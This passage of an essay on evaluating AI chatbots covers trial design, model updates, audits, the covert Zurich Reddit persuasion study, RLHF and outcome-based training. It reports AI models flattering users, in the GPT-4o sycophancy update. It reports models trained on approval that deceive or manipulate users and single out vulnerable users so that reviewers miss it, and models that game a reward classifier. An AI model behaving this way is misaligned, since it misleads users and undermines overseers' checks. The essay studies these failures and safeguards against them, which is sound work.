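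The survey would then show that 50% of the chatbot group got a benefit (360 of 720 answers), compared with 40% of the other group (300 of 750). This false effect of 10 points is twice the size of the real effect the council hoped to find. The council could not detect the problem from the response rates of 72% and 75%, so similar dropout in two groups does not rule out this kind of bias. Payment records avoid the problem because they cover everyone.

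### When the model changes during the trial

If follow-up lasts a year, the supplier will probably have replaced the language model before the council has its results. A supplier can also change a model without telling anyone. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a model in a planned cybersecurity study had started refusing more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available.

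The council could ask the supplier to keep one version of the model available until the trial ends, though the council would still have to update the chatbot's information whenever benefit rules changed. This would give a clear result, but people may no longer want that model by then. Alternatively, the council could let the model improve during the trial, as long as every family in the chatbot group gets each update at the same time and the council records the date. The comparison between the groups would remain fair, but the result would describe a year of a changing service rather than any particular model. That may be more useful to a council deciding whether to keep paying for the service.

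The council could also randomise when each school gets the chatbot. Many organisations introduce new software in stages anyway, so deciding the order by lottery adds little work. Schools that are still waiting serve as the comparison group for those that already have it. But the comparison ends once every school has the chatbot, so the council would have to make the last schools wait a full year to learn whether families keep their benefits.

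An *adaptive trial* changes how participants are assigned as results come in, for example by sending more new families to whichever version of the chatbot is doing best. This works well when outcomes arrive quickly. Officials may take months to decide a claim, so the council would have to base its changes on the number of forms submitted, which is only a proxy. It should also keep sending a fixed share of new families to the website. Otherwise it might end up comparing chatbot users from the spring with website users from the previous autumn.

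Repeating the full trial for every update would be far too slow. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* proposes a cycle in which an organisation measures its product's impact once, tests later changes with A/B tests and proxies, and runs another impact evaluation when the product, its users or the world has changed enough. Deciding how much change is enough is difficult. Since proxies can fail when a model's style changes, a completely new way of talking to families is probably a better reason for another trial than a small gain in accuracy.

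### Testing in stages

Most organisations shouldn't begin with a trial of this size. In 2025 the Agency Fund, which supports social programmes, and its partners proposed testing AI tools at four levels. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) develops the idea with advice from 30 experts and sets a minimum for each level.

| Level | Question for the benefits chatbot | Minimum evaluation |
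|---|---|---|
| Model | Are its answers correct and safe? | Experts review answers to 30–50 typical requests, with at least one measure of safety |
| Product | Do families use it? | Records of first and repeated use, and an A/B test of improvements |
| User | Do families understand what they can claim, and do they apply? | One measure of behaviour, a short survey, an early warning of harm and a check against real outcomes |
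| Impact | Do more eligible families get paid? | A comparison group, a large enough sample and one or a few fixed versions |

Output ratings belong to the first level, while downstream outcomes appear only at the last two. J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* advises funders to match their demands to a product's stage and not to ask for impact evaluations too early. The dilution calculation supports this advice. If only 5% of families used the chatbot, the council would need 400 times as many families as with full use, or about 37,600 per group. With a cheap pilot, the council could discover such low use before wasting a year. Wilder and Zhou say researchers should use pilots to find practical problems, not to claim that a system works.

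The minimums are low, though. By the rule of three, a chatbot that made no dangerous mistakes in 50 test requests could still plausibly make as many as 600 in 10,000 requests. Repeated use is also a strange goal for a benefits chatbot. A family that gets everything right in one evening has no reason to come back, so the council would do better to count completed forms.

Organisations may also never reach the last level, because the earlier ones are cheaper and produce encouraging numbers sooner. A funder could reduce this risk by agreeing at the start how much use would trigger an impact evaluation and setting aside the money for it.

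### Stricter trials or broader audits

Machine learning researchers often have little reason to run such a trial. Wilder and Zhou argue that their field gives the most credit to projects that both invent a new method and deploy it, but doesn't always require rigorous evidence that the method helped anyone. This encourages researchers to treat deployment itself as the achievement.

Wilder and Zhou are particularly critical of simple before-and-after comparisons. If successful claims had been rising by one percentage point a month before the chatbot launched, a rise of three points over the next three months would be no evidence that it worked. In a hypothetical example from the UK guidance, a government website replaces an old chatbot with an AI one two months after a general redesign. Satisfaction rises and calls to the help centre fall. The evaluators conclude from the timing, surveys and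 interviews that the new chatbot contributed. This is reasonable when randomisation is impossible, but fewer calls could also mean that people had given up. Randomly showing the new chatbot to half of the visitors would have given a much clearer answer.

Wilder and Zhou call for stricter trials, but they also argue for giving more credit to work that nobody has deployed. Whether a project reaches the public can depend on luck, such as the priorities of one official. A researcher who needs to publish something new may also steer a partner away from a simple solution. In the council's case, filling in forms automatically from existing records might help more families than a chatbot, but it would make a less impressive machine learning paper. Wilder and Zhou would therefore credit both researchers who help a partner use standard tools well and those who develop methods with a "strongly plausible"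 path to impact.

This seems right as a way of rewarding research, but plausibility is a poor substitute for evidence of benefit. Message experts, for example, couldn't predict which messages would persuade people. A journal can publish a promising method without implying that it has already helped anyone.

*Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) instead presents Impact-AI, a method for auditing systems already in use by projects that claim to use AI for good. Auditors study a project's documents and hold at least four interviews, two with someone who runs the project and two with someone responsible for the technology. The interviews cover 68 topics in 218 questions, and auditors sometimes interview users or other affected people too. The auditors then rate the project on 32 criteria, using a five-step scale from green to red.

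An audit could reveal problems that the council's trial would miss. Auditors ask why the project needs AI at all, whether the people it affects helped design it, how users can complain, how much energy it uses and who will pay for it later. For example, the trial could show that the chatbot raises successful claims by 5 points without revealing that the council has no money to run it after the first year. Some of the audit's questions may be hard to answer for a chatbot built on a commercial model, since Reuel and colleagues found that developers' reporting on environmental impact is sparse and declining.

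But the audit has no comparison group, so it can't show whether families receive more money because of the chatbot. It also relies heavily on the people who run the project, who may sincerely believe it works. A project could get green ratings for participation and transparency yet have no effect on anyone's income. Züger and colleagues are therefore too optimistic in saying the method provides evidence of a system's "actual impact". It is better suited to checking whether a project is well run and accountable, and a council could add it to a trial at fairly low cost.

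### Consent

A well-designed trial can still be wrong to run. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Their own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), covers 1,061 posts, of which they analysed the 478 that users had not deleted. For each post, an LLM judge picked the best of 16 drafts, and a researcher checked that draft for harmful content.

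The outcome was whether the person who wrote the post awarded a "delta", the forum's mark for a changed view. About 17% of the AI comments earned one when the model was given only the post, and 18% did when it was also given guesses about the post author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. For a model trained on comments that had previously earned deltas, the rate was 9%. The rate for human comments was 3%, but the researchers had not randomly assigned posts to human or AI replies, so that comparison is weaker than those among the three AI versions. The researchers also never posted the drafts the judge rejected, so the study can't show whether the ones it chose were more persuasive.

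The forum's users had not agreed to take part, and its rules banned AI-generated comments. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the AI accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the topic was important enough to justify it. The university initially called the risks minimal.

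The university's ethics committee had reviewed the project and made recommendations, but the researchers did not follow them, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning*. The committee's assessments aren't legally binding, according to a spokesperson quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers*. The lead researcher received a formal warning, the team decided not to publish, and the committee said it would consult online communities before future experiments.

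In *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons that taking part in research is a service, so participants must know about the risks even when they are low. Some of the harm fell on people who never received an AI comment. If members can no longer trust that they are talking to other people, the forum loses much of its value. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the comments, suggests that individual consent may therefore not be enough and that researchers may also need to consult the community.

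Defenders of such experiments can reply that untested deployment is also an experiment on the public. A company can release a persuasive chatbot to millions of people without a comparison group, an ethics review or any plan to check whether it harms them. It seems perverse that giving the chatbot to a random half of them and measuring the effects should attract more scrutiny than giving it to all of them.

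This is a good argument for examining deployments more closely and for running trials of systems that people would encounter anyway. It does little to defend the Zurich study, because without the experiment nobody would have sent those accounts, with their invented life stories, to that forum. The experiment by Velez and colleagues shows that researchers can study hidden persuasion among people who have at least signed up and been paid, although its chatbot also concealed its aim from participants.

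The council can tell families that it is testing a new service, make clear that the chatbot is an AI and let them keep their records out of the study. A letter about a trial of unclaimed benefits may prompt families in the comparison group to claim, which would make the chatbot look less effective, but the council can enroll more families so that the trial can detect a smaller difference. Withholding the chatbot for a while is hard to call unfair, because every family keeps the phone line and the website and the council doesn't yet know whether the chatbot helps. If the council can't serve every school at once, a lottery is also a fair way to decide which ones go first.

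## Selecting and training models on outcomes

The council could use its trial to improve the chatbot as well as to judge it, by training the model to give the kind of advice that preceded payments to families. Developers rarely train models this way and rely mostly on what people think of a reply just after reading it.

### Training on immediate preference

Developers usually begin by training a language model to imitate good replies. They then use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one, and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these choices. The language model writes many more replies, the reward model scores them, and each round of training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers also subtract a penalty, so that the model doesn't drift into strange text that happens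 to score well:

reward = predicted preference − β × drift from the starting model

A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Training on ratings resembles picking the best-rated of many replies, so it also risks selecting for flattery. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for models optimised for users' well-being, points out that preferences from a single session are easy to collect, while long-term outcomes are rarely measured and hard to turn into a training signal.

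Developers could replace the predicted preference in the formula with an outcome, or add the outcome to it. They could also leave the model unchanged and use predicted outcomes to choose among its replies.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

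The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

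The A/B test was randomised, but it measured clicks, preferences and usage, which can all improve when a model flatters people. A larger test would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the same mistake. (OpenAI did not report how many users came to harm, or what happened when it removed the thumbs-up signal alone, so it's unclear how much the clicks contributed.)

OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promises to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help, but satisfaction is still an opinion, and in the four-week companionship trial people grew more attached to friendlier models even though those models did not improve their health.

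### Predicting how a hateful poster will respond

For counterspeech, a developer could try to predict what the hateful poster will do next. *Echoes of Discord* (Song, Perez and colleagues, 2025) collected 1.4 million comments from 42 Reddit forums where hate speech is common, and used classifiers to find 5,723 pairs of hateful comments and replies that challenged them. The hateful poster came back with a comment that wasn't hateful in 47% of these pairs, came back with more hate in 20%, and didn't return in 33%.

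The researchers then trained models to predict which of these reactions would follow. The best was a version of BERT, a small language model from 2018, with an F1 score of 0.77 on pairs it had not seen. Always guessing the most common reaction would score 0.31.

A developer could use this predictor to filter replies. An LLM would write ten replies to a hateful comment, the predictor would estimate how the poster would react to each, and the developer would discard those likely to provoke more hate. Song and colleagues suggest using their predictor to identify good replies, but they didn't test whether doing so reduces hate. They observed the reactions in their dataset and used a classifier to label which were hateful, but the predictor can only estimate reactions to new replies.

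The score of 0.77 probably overstates how useful the filter would be. The model still scored 0.73 when given only the hateful comment, so much of its accuracy may come from predicting which people will come back angry whatever the reply says. It scored 0.74 from the reply alone, but this doesn't show that the reply changed the outcome, because people answer vicious comments differently from mild ones. A filter has to compare replies to the same comment, which the study didn't test.

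Song and colleagues also left out exchanges in which nobody posted after the counterspeech, because many such threads had ended on their own. Some of the excluded exchanges may have been successes, in which a good reply ended the argument.

### Training counterspeech on predicted outcomes

Some of the same researchers had already used such predictions to generate replies. Hong, Blanco and colleagues (2024), in *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech*, aimed for two outcomes: a non-hateful return by the poster and a civil conversation afterwards. They scored a conversation's incivility as:

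incivility = 0.8 × uncivil comments − 0.2 × civil comments

Each person counts as the square root of the number of comments they write, so four uncivil comments add 2 to the uncivil total if one person writes them all and 4 if four people write one each.

The researchers trained classifiers on real Reddit conversations to predict both outcomes from a hateful comment and the reply to it. They then tried several ways of steering Llama 2. In one, they asked the model for a reply that would keep the conversation civil, generated ten, and kept the one the classifier rated best. In another, they used reinforcement learning, with the classifier's prediction in place of the predicted preference. A reply received 2 points for low predicted incivility, 1 for medium and 0 for high, minus the penalty for drift. They also trained the model to imitate existing counterspeech, including a collection by experts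 from charities and similar groups.

Two graduate assistants judged 50 replies from each of three versions.

| Version | Predicted to lead to a civil conversation | Judged effective |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for civility, best of ten | 86% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning | 77% | 72% |
| Imitating experts' counterspeech | 23% | 80% |

The versions rank in opposite orders in the two columns. Some of the best-of-ten replies were essays or letters, which look odd on social media, but the classifier evidently did not penalize them for it.

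Neither column measures a downstream outcome. Hong and colleagues thought it difficult and arguably unethical to post the replies, so they observed outcomes only for the old conversations they used to train the classifiers. The 86% is also circular, because they used the same classifier to choose the replies and to grade them.

Such a score can be misleading. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 replies would really lead to a civil conversation. A classifier approves 140 of those (70%) and mistakenly approves 240 of the other 800 (30%). If the developer sends only approved replies, the predicted success rate is 100%, but the real one is 37% (140 of 380). The filter is still useful because it nearly doubles the success rate from 20%. But a model trained on the classifier's approval can learn to write more replies like the 240 bad ones, and its reward will keep rising while the real success rate falls.

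### Rating a reply after seeing its consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) kept human-style ratings but changed when the rater gives them. Suppose a customer who wants 8K resolution asks a chatbot about three televisions. If the chatbot falsely promises 8K, it will get a good rating at the end of the chat but a bad one after the television arrives.

The method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, works as follows:

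1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. A simulator shows the customer whether the product meets the requirement.
3. The customer compares two such experiences and picks the better one.
4. Developers train the chatbot on these choices, as in ordinary RLHF.

In the main experiments, Llama 3.1 70B played both the customer and the simulator. The researchers trained other versions of the chatbot on ratings that customers gave before step 2. They scored the real value of each purchase on a scale from −1 to 1. A product that failed the requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and the cheapest product that met the requirement scored 1.

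Training on immediate ratings made a chatbot deceptive. In one experiment with Llama 2, simulated satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average value of the purchases was −0.71. Training on ratings given with hindsight instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised the average value to 0.18.

The researchers then tested two versions of a Llama 3 chatbot on 200 people, who rated the chatbot once after choosing a product and again after learning whether it met the requirement.

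| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots scored about the same on the first rating, even though one led people to much worse choices. Every outcome during training was simulated. Participants in the study made real choices, but they did not buy the televisions, and the researchers had told them what to look for.

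The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate. The average value was still positive, at 0.12, when the small chatbot's own underlying model was the simulator. But the chatbot must not be able to improve the simulated result through persuasion, and here it can't, because the result depends on facts such as whether a television has 8K resolution. This condition would be much harder to meet in counterspeech or therapy, where the words themselves cause the outcome. A simulated patient has to react to what the chatbot writes, so the chatbot could learn to get good reactions from the simulated patient without learning to help a real one.

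### Simulated people in place of trials

Researchers also use LLMs to simulate experiment participants. They describe a person to the model, show it a message and ask how that person would respond. Within hours, they can estimate the message's effect by repeating this with and without it.

The forecasts can be surprisingly good, given how badly campaign professionals predicted which messages would persuade. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, used GPT-4 to simulate 70 survey experiments on Americans. GPT-4's predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects, which equalled or beat human forecasters. But Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology notes that the model put the effects at about twice their real size. This matters a great deal when deciding whether a message is worth paying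 for, though little when choosing between two messages.

Field experiments are a harder test. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) report that a model predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78% accuracy. It was less accurate on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, the subjects closest to counterspeech. The experiments came from well-known economics papers, so some of the results may have been in the model's training data.

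A language model can simulate people's answers realistically and still estimate an intervention's effects poorly. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three small and now dated models to simulate 59,508 participants in a climate experiment across 62 countries. The models predicted individuals' answers almost as well as a simple regression, with average errors of 24–26 points out of 100 compared with 23–24. But their estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points, compared with 4 for the regression. Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers made the effect estimates less accurate in eight of nine cases.

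Errors were largest for behaviour. The correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was only 0.11 among real participants, but 0.39 among those simulated by GPT-4o mini. Simulated people seem to have a much smaller gap between what they think and what they do, so a chatbot that only persuades people could easily appear to change their behaviour in a simulation.

Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, tested simulations against two field trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. Four models trained on related studies estimated the effect at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. Models trained on a pilot made up of a fifth of the trial's participants gave closer estimates, from 1.6 to 2.8 points. But these estimates mostly reproduced the pilot's results,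 including its chance errors. Across all five Swedish treatments, the pilot-trained models were no more accurate than a forecast of no effect.

Specialised training may help more when there is much more data. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a model trained on questionnaires, personal writing and 63 experiments. On new experiments, Chiron predicted the direction of the effect correctly 90.5% of the time. Its average error in effect size was 0.22 SD, compared with at least 1.25 SD for leading general-purpose models. The people simulated by general-purpose models give answers that are too much alike, and dividing by the resulting very small SD inflates the effect sizes. Still, an error of 0.22 SD is as large as the estimated effect of generative chatbots on depression.

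Simulations are therefore most useful for deciding what to test. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses using them to find the most promising interventions, but warns that the rankings are less precise than they look. A charity with 30 draft messages could simulate them all and run a trial of the five that did best.

Researchers can also combine simulated answers with real ones, using the real ones to correct the model's errors. In Sweden, this improved precision as much as adding up to 15% more participants, but a regression on four questions about vaccine attitudes did about as well. Ordinary study planning can improve precision much more. In Ghana, where the trial randomised whole villages, Batistoni and colleagues calculated that spreading the same number of participants over more villages would help as much as measuring 2.7 times as many people.

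### Slow and sparse feedback

Real outcomes avoid a simulator's errors, but they take longer to collect. A rater can compare two replies in a minute, whereas a therapy trial takes weeks to produce one questionnaire from each person, and developers can't tell from the score which of several hundred messages helped. To detect a difference of 0.2 SD between two versions with 80% power, a developer would need about 392 people per group (2.8² × 2 / 0.2²), or nearly 800 for a single comparison. Liang and colleagues trained their chatbot on 10,000 comparisons. Training can use comparisons that are too noisy to be conclusive individually, but the signal would still be weak.

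Advertisers have a similar problem, because a customer may buy something long after seeing an advertisement. *DMRL* (2026) describes methods that correct for customers who haven't bought anything yet, and others that predict late outcomes from early behaviour, as the surrogate index does. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that Pinterest also relies on early behaviour, and treats a view of less than a second as a bad sign. Early behaviour gives the developer plenty of data, but the model is again learning from a proxy.

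For most charities and health services, using outcomes to choose among a few finished versions of a model is probably more realistic than training on outcomes reply by reply. They could also use past trials to find which rating questions predict benefit, and train on the answers to those questions.

### Rewarding manipulation

A model could learn to do the wrong thing even from perfect outcome data. A counterspeech system rewarded whenever a hateful poster stops posting may learn to threaten people. A vaccine chatbot could raise vaccination rates by exaggerating the danger of the disease.

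*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained models on approval from simulated users and found that the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation or deception, the models learned to identify those users and behaved well with everyone else. A reviewer who read one conversation from each of 50 random users would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

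These models were seeking approval, and hindsight would remove part of their incentive to deceive, because people who discover a deception usually resent it. But hindsight does not help when the manipulation works so well that the person never finds out.

A better safeguard is to limit the means a system may use. Developers could reject any reply that contains a false claim, a threat or an invented identity, and reward outcomes only among the replies that remain. These limits should not be just another term in the reward, because a large enough gain on other terms could then outweigh them, much as new signals seem to have outweighed the one that restrained GPT-4o.

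Such limits need not make a model much less effective. In the conspiracy experiments, a model told to inform people changed their beliefs about as much as one told to persuade them. Enforcing the limits is the harder problem, because a classifier trained to detect threats is also a proxy, and a model can learn to get past it. People would still have to read a sample of conversations, including those with the highest rewards and those with users in distress.

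Developers also need to check the predictor against new trials, since a model in training keeps changing what it writes. They could keep a random share of recipients on the old version and compare real outcomes every few months. If the predicted gain was 10 points and the measured gain is 2, they should stop training on the predictor until they have collected new data. The trial should also measure something that the training didn't reward. For example, if a system was trained to make people who post hateful comments leave a thread, researchers should check whether those people post the same things somewhere else.
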